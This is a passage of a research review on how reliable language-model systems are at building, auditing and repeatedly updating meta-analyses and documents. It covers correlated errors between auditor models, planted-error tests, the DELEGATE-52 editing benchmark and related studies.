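Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, in a test that used the models' internal activity instead of their answers. If two models each accepted 10% of false claims and their errors were independent, both would accept 1% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both would accept 4.2%, and with a correlation of 0.26, both would accept 3.3%.

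Using an auditor from a different family therefore helps a little in this example, but a more accurate auditor would help more. A same-family auditor that accepted only 5% of false claims would reduce shared errors to 2.9%. In the experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, changing families made no consistent difference. Models from different families shared errors on 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% or 8.4% for models from the same family, depending on the method used to read the models. The experiments used simple true-or-false claims and open models weaker than GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, so the percentages may not carry over to AutoAnalysis.

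The surgical test by Vivekanantha and colleagues is closer to what AutoAnalysis does. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro separately extracted the same 384 items. GPT-5.2 was plainly wrong on 25 of them, and Gemini was also wrong on 15 of those 25. Independent errors would have overlapped on only one or two items. Comparing the models' answers might still have revealed some of the shared errors, because two wrong answers can differ. Six of the 15 came from a single study, which suggests that some papers are hard for any reader.

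In an older test, agreement between models did indicate that an answer was more likely to be right. *Collaborative large language models for automated data extraction in living systematic reviews* paired GPT-4-turbo with Claude 3 Opus, and the two models gave the same answer for 87% of items. Those shared answers were 94% accurate, while on the disputed items the models were right only 41% and 50% of the time. A person with an hour to check answers should therefore spend it on the disputed items. But checking only those items would miss about two in five of GPT-4-turbo's errors, because the models agreed on those wrong answers.

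Asking one model the same question many times is no safer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 answers per question from several OpenAI models. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a hard science question matched, the shared answer was wrong 48% of the time. Current models make fewer mistakes on such questions. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, so the remaining mistakes may be harder for a second model to catch.

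AutoAnalysis may face a stronger version of this problem. Its auditor reviews values that another model has already extracted, and Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors correlate more when one model judges another's output than when both judge the same fixed claims. The current design has no way to measure how often the models share a mistake. To find out, the researchers could have Claude extract the numbers without seeing GPT-6 Astra's answers, as they did themselves while developing the system. They could also have people check a random sample of the values on which both models agree.

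### What can go wrong from one run to the next

The published results come from one run, and no report of a later run seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Readers can therefore judge the risks of repeated updating only from the design.

Included papers become the starting points for the next search, so eligibility decisions affect what the system can find later. If the screening model wrongly rejects a paper, the search agent never follows that paper's citations. The system also compares newly found works with every record it already holds, so the rejected paper would presumably stay rejected however often it turned up again. Wrongly including a paper brings in related papers that are off-topic, but this is less serious because they still have to pass screening.

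Citation searching also favours research communities that cite one another. It misses a new experiment that has no citation link to any of the 420 papers, unless a paper added later connects them. The June database search doesn't depend on citations, but its search terms will go out of date. They include GPT, Claude and Midjourney but not Gemini or Copilot, and next year's products may have other names. If the researchers reran the database search once a year with updated terms, they could count the eligible papers that the citation search had missed.

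The models will change too. GPT-6.1 Sol, which screens the records, was released on 29 September 2026, according to endoflife.date's *openai api models*, so it had not been released when the researchers ran their June search. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced successors to both GPT models on 17 November, three weeks after the October run.

The researchers can keep using the old models only for a while. On its *GPT-6 Astra* page, AWS promises to offer that model only until September 2027. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI gave developers six months' notice that it would remove an August 2025 version of GPT-5, which will have been available for about 16 months.

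When a model changes, the researchers can keep the old decisions, but then the analysis mixes two standards, as a living review can. They can instead have the new model judge every paper again, but then the estimate can move without any new evidence, and readers can't tell from the headline number whether the change is a correction or drift.

The researchers could separate the two causes by running the new model on the old papers alone. Suppose the estimate moves from −0.35 to −0.28 in a run that uses a new model. If the new model gives −0.30 on the old papers, the change of model accounts for 0.05 of the movement and the new papers for the other 0.02. Publishing this intermediate figure would take one extra run. Recording the model behind each decision would also help, but Vaccaro and colleagues don't list it among the items in the master table. Even the model's name may not be enough, since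 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives no date to distinguish the default version from a later one.

Each run also re-estimates the headline results, and this repeated testing raises the risk of false alarms. The risk is small for the two main estimates, because both have p-values below 0.001, but greater for the comparisons between types of task or AI. If 20 such characteristics made no difference, about one would still look significant in any run. Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons, and they treat the differences as descriptive.

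A cumulative average can also become out of date even when the system works perfectly. Suppose AI improves so much that six new experiments find human-AI combinations scoring −0.80 against the better of human or AI alone. Adding these to the existing 54 experiments, with equal weight for each, would move the average only from −0.35 to about −0.40. The website would show a recent date and an accurate average, but a company choosing how to use this year's AI would be relying mostly on experiments with older systems. An estimate limited to recent models would be more useful to the company, though much less precise because it would draw on so few experiments.

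## Machine audits of published reviews

The AutoAnalysis researchers audited a collection their own system had just built, while other teams have used language models to recheck work that people published years ago. Published reviews can contain many errors. Ford, Guyatt, Talley and Moayyedi rechecked eight systematic reviews of drugs for irritable bowel syndrome and found 80 errors in the extracted data. Six of the reviews had together missed 22 eligible trials and wrongly included 35 others. The mistakes changed the pooled estimate by at least 10% in five of 16 meta-analyses, and in four they changed whether the result was statistically significant.

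Errors in a published review do not always change its conclusions. When two experienced reviewers redid the main meta-analysis in each of ten reviews from 2020, five results differed from the published ones by more than 10%, but none changed direction or statistical significance. These ten reviews reported their methods unusually well, so others may do worse. One result had at first seemed to change significance, but only because the reviewers redoing it had misjudged whether a study was eligible. An auditor's disagreement with a review is therefore only a reason to check the result again.

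### Checks that need only arithmetic

Two older tools find errors without a language model. Statcheck reads a test result in a paper and recalculates its p-value. If the paper reports t(28) = 1.80 and p = 0.03, statcheck flags the result, because t(28) = 1.80 gives a p-value of about 0.08.

GRIM checks averages of whole numbers. Suppose 25 people rate a product from 1 to 7, and the paper reports an average of 3.47. The ratings must add up to a whole number, but 3.47 × 25 is 86.75. A total of 86 gives an average of 3.44 and a total of 87 gives 3.48, so no set of 25 ratings can average 3.47.

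GRIM catches fewer errors as samples grow. With 25 people, only 25 of the 100 endings from .00 to .99 can occur, so the test would catch about three-quarters of random errors in the decimals. With 80 people it would catch about a fifth, and with 100 or more it would catch none unless the paper gave a third decimal.

*Statistical Errors in Primary Studies*, a write-up of a three-day hackathon, cites a survey in which statcheck found inconsistent p-values in roughly half of the psychology articles it could check. In one in eight papers, the recalculated value changed the statistical conclusion. GRIM flagged at least one impossible average in about half of 71 papers.

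The hackathon team then reran a meta-analysis of eight studies without the four that either tool had flagged. The pooled effect rose from 0.22 to 0.55, because three of the four had found negative effects. The larger figure isn't necessarily more accurate, since some inconsistencies are typing or rounding errors that leave the finding intact. It is usually safer to correct a flagged number, or ask the researchers about it, than to drop the study.

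GRIM can also check the table of numbers that a review extracts, since a copying error can produce an impossible average. But neither tool can detect a missing trial or a genuine number copied from the wrong row, so an auditor has to read the papers to find those.

### Twelve Cochrane reviews, redone

*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes otto-SR, a system that uses language models to screen articles, extract data and judge each study's risk of bias. Its developers first compared it with graduate-level researchers. In a test on 32,357 records, otto-SR found 96.7% of the eligible studies and the researchers found 81.7%. Both rejected about 98% of the ineligible records. Otto-SR extracted 93.1% of data items correctly, against 79.7% for the researchers.

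The developers then used otto-SR to redo and update the main analysis in each of the 12 reviews from one Cochrane issue, starting from 146,276 records. They found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. Two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost one. Three changes in 12 is the same proportion as the four in 16 for irritable bowel drugs, though both samples are small.

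The developers were also updating the reviews, so some of the 50 extra studies may have appeared after the original searches. The 50 therefore can't all be counted as oversights by the Cochrane authors.

The result depended on human checking. Two people reviewed every discrepancy, and the three changes in significance come from data verified by people. In the screening test, otto-SR passed 2.1% of ineligible records. At that rate, about 3,100 ineligible records would have got through, compared with 114 eligible studies. But checking discrepancies can't reveal an error that otto-SR shares with the original review, such as a trial that both missed.

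The accuracy of extraction also depends heavily on how people set up the task. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted a cancer trial's results in a single pass. Of the 12 rows of subgroup results, the model made mistakes in eight and left out two. The same model got every row right as part of a system that first fixed the table's format and then extracted the data in several passes.

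### Reanalysing the original data

An audit can also test the studies that a review pools. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the paper, a dataset and one central claim for each of 180 studies from psychology, economics and political science. The model wrote and ran its own code five times per study, under instructions not to reuse the published statistics.

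It produced a usable effect size for 169 studies. Its conclusion matched the original in 80% of them, but its effect size came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original in only 24% and within 0.20 in 50%.

This does not mean that three-quarters of the studies are wrong. For some, the only available data came from a later replication, and replications often find weaker effects. Analysts can also reasonably choose different variables or controls. Human analysts had already reanalysed 82 of the studies. They came within 0.05 of the published effect in 28% of them, and the model did so in 40%. The model reached the published conclusion in 95% of the 82 studies, compared with 83% for the human analysts.

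A high rate of agreement with published papers may not be a good sign in an auditor. The model may have followed the papers more closely than the human analysts did, because it was told to test the claim using the paper, while they were free to choose their own methods. Its effect sizes correlated moderately with the published ones (0.46) and barely with the human analysts' (0.11).

The choice of what to flag greatly affects the workload. If Holtdirk and colleagues had asked people to examine every study whose effect size differed by more than 0.05, the list would have contained about 128 of the 169. A list of changed conclusions would have contained about 34.

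### Where systems lose studies and misplace results

A review can miss a study because the search never finds it or because the reviewer wrongly rejects it. *MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that separates these two failures. It contains 422 meta-analyses from Nature Portfolio journals and a pool of 140,585 articles, which includes both the articles the original reviewers used and similar ones that don't meet the reviewers' criteria. For example, in a review of whether people who have recovered from depression should keep taking antidepressants to prevent a relapse, an article can match the topic but have the wrong patients, comparison or follow-up period.

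Suppose the original reviewers used 20 articles, an AI system's search finds 18 of them, and its final report uses 10 of those. The search missed two and the selection dropped eight, so a better search would hardly help. In MetaSyn's results, likewise, finding more of the right articles did not guarantee better selection, and the systems' inclusion criteria could differ greatly from the experts'. *The 52.7% Problem* (2026), a blog post on what seems to be an earlier version of the benchmark, reports that searches could find 90.9% of the right studies but calls the systems' selection "alarmingly unreliable".

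MetaSyn treats the original reviewers' decisions as correct, so if a system includes an eligible trial that they missed, the benchmark counts it as a mistake. The otto-SR team counted such a trial as a discovery once two people had checked it. Since the eight irritable bowel reviews missed 22 trials, some of the apparent mistakes in MetaSyn could be correct inclusions.

Another benchmark, SciConBench, tests the last step, in which an agent searches the web and writes a scientific conclusion. The best agent in its preprint scored 0.337 out of 1 for factual agreement with experts' conclusions.

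A system can also choose the right study and take the wrong result from it. A trial may report deaths in hospital, deaths after 90 days and deaths in several subgroups, and a review may need only one of these. *MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that labels every result with its study, comparison, population, outcome, time point and conditions of analysis. The paper also traces what happened in systems without these labels.

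In one case, a review of a procedure that removes blood clots after large strokes needed the number of deaths within 90 days, but the general-purpose agent OpenHands took the number of deaths in hospital from one trial instead.

| | Deaths with the procedure | Deaths without it | Ratio of the two risks | Difference per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In hospital (wrong result) | 42 of 178 | 44 of 174 | 0.93 | 17 |
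| Within 90 days (right result) | 68 of 177 | 71 of 171 | 0.93 | 31 |

The error would be easy to miss because every number is genuine and the ratio is the same to two decimals. But anyone who used the wrong row to estimate how many deaths the procedure might prevent would get little more than half the right figure.

In another trial in the same review, a system called meta-pipe recorded that 58 treated patients had died or had the most severe disability, when the correct number was 36. The error carried through to its calculations and the final manuscript.

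MetaRigor itself makes many mistakes. Its developers ran it on seven reviews, starting from data extraction to exclude search errors. Of the 1,864 facts in the final documents, 17% were wrong, and the documents were missing 594 of the 2,133 facts in the reference set. The next-best system, OpenAI's Codex, got 26% of its facts wrong.

Part of MetaRigor's advantage comes from using ordinary code for steps that follow fixed rules. When the developers gave some of those steps back to the language model, the share of high-risk ratings MetaRigor identified fell from 69% to 15%. The code also opens each location the model cites and saves the text it finds. This proves that the passage exists but not that it supports the claim, so the developers measure the two separately.

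*Auditing a superconducting database built by a large language model* (Lu, 2026) describes a database of 3,137 records that stores the source sentence beside every value. Two other models audited 500 of the records. In 93.4% of those, the value was in the text and referred to the right compound. If the rest of the database is similar, about 200 records fail that test despite having a source sentence.

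### Real errors and false alarms

Researchers have also used AI to check individual papers, with mixed results. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published mathematics papers. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and all five were real. One was in a 2023 proof that Castillo-Ramirez had co-written and had wondered about for some time.

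An audit in astrophysics went worse. In November 2026 a widely shared post on X announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports that many of these were the AI's own errors, which experts spotted quickly. The first on the list was a paper's statement that its simulations matched observations, which Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, thought perhaps generous but supported by evidence. The post mentioned 50,000 papers, but most got only a shallow screen for problems such as plagiarism and retractions. The 872 reported errors came from a closer look at 659 papers.

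Castillo-Ramirez checked every flag before reporting any of them, and a gap in a proof is easier to settle than a dispute over how well a simulation fits. The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how many claims are sound. If 20 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and an auditor catches 18 of them but also flags 5% of the sound ones, then 49 of its 67 flags, nearly three-quarters, will be false alarms.

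### Auditing the auditor with planted errors

The planted-error method measures how many mistakes an auditor notices. Someone inserts errors into a document, keeps a list of them, and counts how many the auditor reports.

Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)*, deliberately added errors to a data table during a scoping review, which maps the research on a broad topic. A person had extracted the data from ten documents on health and urban planning. The researchers changed the publication dates, mislabelled policies, swapped columns and rows, and inserted unrelated sentences. They then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the documents and instructed it to compare them carefully with the table.

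It marked nine of the ten wrong dates as correct. It missed both the swapped columns and the swapped rows, and cited page numbers as the source of the misplaced entries. In all, it found two of the 39 planted errors. Before the researchers planted them, it had proposed 53 corrections and additions to the original table, and the human reviewer thought 12 of these were potentially useful.

The researchers ran this test in autumn 2024, and results about language models go out of date quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on newer models and concluded that 44% no longer held. Three later tests of error detection used newer models: *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) and *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026).

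| Test | Best model | Known errors | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stewart-Evans and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the only one tested (autumn 2024) | 39 in one table about ten documents | 5% |
| Xi and colleagues | GPT-5 (2025) | 713, one per paper | 39%, with ten guesses per paper |
| Litvak | GPT-5.5 (June 2026) | 100, ten per paper | 71% |
| Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott | Codex 5.6 Sol (July 2026) | One per paper | 99% |

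The tests used different documents and different errors, so the last column does not show a single trend. But Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also compared older and newer models on their own benchmark, and the share of errors found by the best models rose from around 30% to about five in six over the eighteen months to February 2026. An auditor built on a current model should therefore do far better than the one in the scoping review.

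The 99% figure comes from economics papers that each contained one error, of a type the researchers had defined in a codebook. Models found a smaller share of the errors when a paper contained several, as a self-updating analysis might after a year of edits. Their confidence scores were also too unreliable to show which papers a person could safely skip.

Litvak's errors were harder to catch. The models quickly caught all the errors in the first set, so Litvak began deleting text as well as altering it. No system caught seven of the final 100 errors, all of them deletions. One deletion removed a paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. The lost qualifier in the ministry's transformer paper is the same kind of omission.

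Combining different models helped, but running the same model three times did not. Together, the general-purpose models caught 91 errors, and two commercial reviewing tools raised the total to 93. This is more encouraging than Gorbett and colleagues' finding that changing model families made no consistent difference. Human reviewers can also help. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a human reviewer found four errors in how results were presented, and no model found more than one of them, though three of the models found errors that the reviewer had missed.

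The main burden of combining systems is reading all their comments. Running GPT-5.5 cost only about 30 cents a paper, but the 11 systems on Litvak's leaderboard made 3,641 comments on ten papers, many of them presumably duplicates. Litvak did not measure how many were false alarms.

### Planting errors in a strategy paper

The ministry could test the auditor of its transformer paper in the same way. Xi and colleagues started from recent, peer-reviewed papers so that models were unlikely to have memorised the originals and existing flaws were less likely to confuse the scoring. They also filtered out trivial changes. The ministry could start from a version its analysts had checked by hand and plant new errors for each test, so that nobody could tune the auditor to the old ones.

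*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) lists errors to plant, including altered numbers, reversed trends, reversed descriptions of a method and claims reworded to sound stronger. The scoping review and MetaRigor suggest two more, a figure in the wrong row and a figure for the wrong date. Litvak's results suggest deleting some qualifiers as well. The analysts could number the claims, as *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) did, so that a program can score the audit by comparing the auditor's list of bad claims with the answer key. No second model would then have to judge whether a comment matches an error.

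The result gives a rough estimate of how many real errors remain:

real errors in total ≈ real errors found ÷ share of planted errors found

Suppose the auditor finds 15 of 25 planted errors, or 60%, and also finds 12 real ones. The paper probably contained about 20 real errors, so about eight remain. But with only 25 planted errors, the auditor's true detection rate could be from about 39% to 79%, so between three and 19 real errors could remain.

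The estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones, and Litvak warns that nobody knows whether they are. One way to check is to use known real errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) did this with errors that mathematicians had later corrected in their own papers. Even with eight attempts per paper, both methods it tested missed roughly 40% of the known errors. They also flagged several other passages per paper, some of which may have contained real errors that the mathematicians had not noticed.

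Corrections made after an audit need checking too. *ORCHID* (2026) describes a database of thermodynamic measurements that six language-model agents searched for errors before its release. Despite earlier checks, 3–4% of most kinds of entry were wrong, as were 10.9% of the thermochemical records. A second audit showed that the corrections could introduce new errors. After the next round of corrections, the researchers inspected 155 records drawn from the groups they had just changed.

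## DELEGATE-52 and the damage done by repeated editing

Any edit can damage a document, including one meant to correct it. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how the damage builds up by giving models pairs of edits in which the second should undo the first. Each pair should return the document to its original state, so any difference is damage. With this method, nobody has to write a correct version by hand for every edit.

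The DELEGATE-52 benchmark covers documents from 52 professional domains, including accounts, recipes, subtitles, music notation and Python code. Each of its 310 test cases has a real document of 2,000–5,000 tokens and typically five to ten pairs of edits. Each also includes related documents that the edits don't require, because people who delegate work rarely hand over only the files needed.

### One pair of edits

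One of the documents is an accounting ledger from Hack Club, a non-profit. One instruction is to split the ledger into separate files by expense category, and the instruction that reverses it is to merge the files into a single ledger in date order. The model does the merge in a new session, where it sees the category files but not the original ledger.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the ledger lists 100 payments. While splitting it into category files, the model drops a $40 payment and copies a $1,250 payment as $1,520. The merge can't repair either mistake because the category files don't contain the correct information. The new ledger has 99 payments, one of them wrong, and its total is $230 too high. By a simple count, 98% of the original payments are still correct, but the next pair of edits starts from this damaged ledger.

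Laban and colleagues wrote separate scoring software for each domain. For a recipe, the software extracts the ingredients, the steps and the tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. If a model changes 200 g of butter to 800 g, the score falls, but if it writes 0.2 kg instead, the score stays the same. The score after k edits is

RS@k = sim(s, ŝ)

Here s is the original document, ŝ is the document after k/2 pairs of edits, and sim is the similarity between them, from 0 to 1.

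### What 20 edits did, and what 100 did

Nineteen models each made 20 edits in a row to every document, with no human checks in between. The table gives the scores of six models as percentages.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
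| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The three best models lost an average of 25% of the content, and the average across all 19 models was about 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss works out to about 1% per edit, the same damage rate assumed earlier for the ministry's transformer paper. GPT-5.4 lost about 1.7% per edit.

Short tests can mislead anyone choosing a model for this kind of work. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20.

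Laban and colleagues also ran four OpenAI models for 100 edits. GPT-5.4 scored 80% after 10 edits, 66% after 50 and 59% after 100. None of the models levelled off, but their losses slowed a great deal. If GPT-5.4's score had kept falling by a fifth every ten edits, it would have finished at about 10%.

The damage probably slows because some content is much more fragile than the rest, and models damage it early. If every claim ran the same risk, there would be no such slowdown. Repeating the same edits also limits the damage. Most documents had fewer than ten pairs of edits, so tasks were repeated many times in a run of 100. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 scored 87% after repeating one pair of edits ten times, but 67% when the tasks varied. A document that gets the same routine update every month may therefore hold up better than one that people keep reorganising.

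### A few severe failures

In individual runs, a model often handled several pairs of edits almost perfectly and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single pair. Laban and colleagues call a loss of at least ten points in one pair a critical failure, and these failures account for about 80% of all the damage. The averages hide these sudden losses and make the decline look steady.

GPT-5.4 had at least one critical failure within 20 edits in 55% of its runs. These failures lowered its score by an average of about 26 points across all runs, which works out to about 48 points per affected run. The other 45% of runs had only small losses. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better mainly because fewer of its runs (38%) had critical failures.

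If most of the damage happens in a few bad updates, checking every update could catch much of it before the next update builds on it. This would help less with the kind of drift in the ministry's paper, where each small edit looks harmless.

The check would have to cover content, because a document's length is a poor sign of damage. The weaker models mostly deleted things, and a reader might notice that a document had shrunk. But missing items explained only about a quarter of the damage done by Anthropic's Claude 4.6 models, and the rest was content that was still there but wrong.

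Asking a language model whether two versions match is also unreliable. Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how closely edited documents matched the originals, and compared its ratings with scores from their own software. For versions of similar length, the correlation was only 0.47, so the ratings explained about 22% of the variation in the scores. For the transformer paper, ordinary code could instead list every number, date and citation in both versions and flag any that changed.

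### Long documents, extra files and tools

Repeated editing damaged longer documents more. In a test on five domains, GPT-5.4 scored 91% after 20 edits on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 60% on documents of about 10,000. After only two edits, the scores were 97% and 90%. Ten thousand tokens is roughly 7,500 English words, a normal length for a policy paper.

The unneeded files also lowered scores. When Laban and colleagues removed them, GPT-5.4's score after two edits barely changed, but its score after 20 edits rose from 71.5% to 77.8%. A system that maintains the transformer paper would collect old surveys, supplier reports and news items over time, and it would be safer to give the model only those each update needs.

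In the main test, the models had to write out each edited file in full. Laban and colleagues then let four OpenAI models read and write files and run Python code, so the models could in principle change a few lines and leave the rest alone. All four did worse with these tools, by about six points on average and three for GPT-5.4.

In *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, a Hacker News discussion of the paper, Simon Willison objected that a model that reads a whole file and writes it back is still rewriting the whole document, just with an extra step. He is largely right, since the models had no tool made for replacing a single passage. But they could have written code to do it, and GPT-5.4 used code for 45% of its edits. Laban and colleagues call their set-up basic and leave better ones to future work. The result is therefore weak evidence about how an agent with good editing tools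 would perform.

Results varied widely between domains. Seventeen of the 19 models edited Python code without loss. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for delegated work in a domain if it scores at least 98%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 11 of the 52 domains. In a separate analysis of single pairs of edits, GPT-5.2 did best on repetitive, structured documents and worst on natural prose, which makes up most of a strategy paper.

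GPT-5.2 also had more trouble splitting, merging or classifying material across a whole document than changing individual pieces of text, though the link between the kind of edit and difficulty was weak. Tasks that combined several operations were clearly harder. Scores averaged 94% on tasks with one operation and 83% on tasks with five.

### Is undoing edits a fair test?

Microsoft, where all three researchers work, published a clarification after the paper attracted attention. *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls DELEGATE-52 a stress test that doesn't measure whether models complete tasks or satisfy users. It adds that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification, specialised tools and human oversight. This is plausible, but Microsoft sells such systems and gives no figures for how much these measures help.

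A more basic objection is that people rarely ask for an edit and then its reversal, so some of the measured damage comes from an undoing step that ordinary updates don't have. The scores can't show how much, because they cover each edit and its reversal together. The edits are also unusually demanding. The ledger task makes the model handle every line, whereas an update to the transformer paper might change two paragraphs.

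In other ways the test is too easy. Every edit has to be reversible, which rules out summarising and most changes of style. Such edits caused the drift in the transformer paper, and no model could restore the lost survey from the shortened sentence. The models also carried out only part of the instruction in about one step in six, and a half-finished edit is probably easier to undo. DELEGATE-52 also adds no new evidence, so it can't test whether a model puts new facts in the right place.

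Martin and Van Durme measure preservation without undoing any edits. They compare the old and new versions word by word and calculate the percentage of the original that survives verbatim. This works on real updates and takes almost no computation. But they point out that a good revision may rewrite a lot of text, so a low percentage is a reason to check the update but doesn't prove that anything went wrong.

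The 25% figure is probably out of date. The score after 20 edits rose from 14.7% for the version of GPT-4o released in November 2024 to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. Nobody seems to have published DELEGATE-52 scores for later models such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

The nearest later evidence is *DocOps* (July 2026), a benchmark of agents that edit office documents and PDFs. The agents often made edits that looked right locally while losing track of the document as a whole. One agent edited individual pages of a PDF, but the finished file still contained outdated or misplaced parts. Other agents completed their edits but broke formulas or the heading hierarchy.

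### How an earlier error misleads the next edit

DELEGATE-52 shows that damage accumulates in a document. In a self-updating analysis, an old mistake can also influence the model's new reasoning.

*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu et al., 2026) measured this influence on problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles. Eleven models solved the problems from scratch, then again with one or two wrong solutions in the prompt and instructions to check each solution before writing their own. Accuracy generally fell by 10–20%, and some small models did far worse. On one set of competition problems, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 19% after seeing a single wrong solution.

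The strongest models were affected less. Averaged over four mathematics competitions, one wrong solution lowered GPT-5's score by about three percentage points and Gemini 3 Pro's by about two. The researchers had picked problems that good open models solved only some of the time, so the effect would presumably be smaller on easy problems. Still, a loss of two or three points per update would matter in a document updated 52 times a year.

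To see what the models were picking up from the wrong solutions, Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. For 4, 7, 8 and 8, one answer is (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4. Each attempt can be drawn as a tree of operations, and the researchers counted how many changes it takes to turn one tree into another. Models that had seen a wrong attempt produced trees closer to it than models that started fresh did, so they were following its steps and not just copying a wrong number.

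Most models still did clearly worse than when they started from scratch, even when the prompt stated that the earlier solution was wrong. Even when models worked out for themselves that the solution was wrong, only some of them recovered. Cleaning up the earlier solution before showing it to the model helped, as did training models to start again after rejecting a draft, but neither restored full accuracy.

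In the transformer paper, this would affect the stockpile calculation. Say an auditor finds that the number of spare transformers was calculated from a delivery time of 42 months instead of 24. It would be safer to have the model redo the calculation from the survey without the old passage, and then compare the two results, because asking it to correct the faulty passage would leave the old reasoning in its context. This takes little work for one calculation, but redoing the whole paper this way would lose the reduction in work that makes updating attractive.

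Outdated conclusions can mislead a model in much the same way. *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026) tested small models (0.6 to 8 billion parameters) on notes inherited from another agent, some containing a conclusion that was no longer true. When a current note was also present, the larger models mostly ignored the outdated one. When the researchers removed the current note, every model usually followed the outdated conclusion, at rates of 69–97%. The larger models had done well by comparing the two notes rather than by recognizing that a conclusion was old.

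Frontier models are far larger and may be more likely to question old information. But if the search step misses a new survey of manufacturers, even a very capable model has little reason to question the old delivery time, because nothing in the transformer paper contradicts it.

### Revising without new evidence

In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could repair its own mistakes if it reread its work often enough. The researchers had five models and a group of non-experts answer questions, then showed them their answers and let them revise.

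In one task, models and people picked which of four explanations best matched an answer to a mathematics problem. Revision changed the models' accuracy by between −1.8% and +0.6%, while people improved by 6%. In another, they read film reviews and guessed the reviewer's rating from 1 to 10. After revision, all five models' errors grew, by 5–29%, while people's errors shrank by 18%.

People had more room to improve at rating the film reviews. Even after revising, the average person was less accurate than four of the five models had been on their first attempt. The experiment shows that people gained something from a second look and the models did not, but it doesn't show that people rate reviews better.

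Tao and colleagues express the gain from a revision in bits:

ΔI = log₂ p₂ − log₂ p₁

For questions with a single right answer, p₁ is the share of repeated runs in which the model is right before the revision, and p₂ is the share afterwards. A model that is right in five runs out of ten before revising and six afterwards has gained log₂(0.6 / 0.5), or about 0.26 bits. When the researchers extended the test to up to five passes, the gain per pass fell to nearly zero after the first revision. Their explanation is that a model gets no new information about the question from rereading its own answer, so it is in effect answering again.

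The instructions caused part of the harm on film reviews. They asked the model to agree or disagree with the earlier rating, which may have encouraged changes. When a neutral instruction told the models to revise only after finding a specific error, they revised much less and did less damage, but still some. Most of the models date from 2024 or early 2025, but GPT-5.2 showed a similar pattern in an additional test.

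Tao and colleagues also tried telling the models whether each answer was right, without revealing the correct one. Guessing at random among the other three explanations would fix a wrong answer 33% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41% of its wrong answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37%, but GPT-4o matched chance, and the models from Mistral and Meta corrected just 17%. Every model scored higher overall than with unaided revision, partly because it now kept at least 97% of its correct answers.

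A checker may therefore be worth having even if the model is poor at fixing what it flags, because it also shows which passages the model should not touch. When the search finds nothing new and no check has found an error, it is safest to update only the date of the latest search. The tests by Chen, Li and colleagues showed that simply telling an agent to reflect and revise can damage a report.

### Rewriting everything or changing one item

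If the model has to change something, the next decision is how much of the document to let it rewrite. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Agentic Context Engineering*, using the notes that AI agents keep about how to do their work. The agents did everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as splitting a bill among flatmates, and recorded what they learned.

In one case, the model rewrote all its notes after every task. After 60 steps, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no notes. This is a single example, but it looks like the sudden failures in DELEGATE-52.

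Zhang and colleagues' own system, ACE, keeps the notes as a list of separate items, each with an identifier and counts of how often it helped or did harm. After a task, the model proposes new items, and ordinary code merges them into the list. Because the model never writes out the full list, it can't shorten it all by accident. The system also removes items that nearly duplicate others, so it could still lose a detail.

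To isolate the effect of itemised updates, the researchers ran ACE with and without them, using the model DeepSeek-V3.1.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No notes | 53.3% |
| ACE, without itemised updates | 56.9% |
| ACE, with itemised updates | 70.3% |

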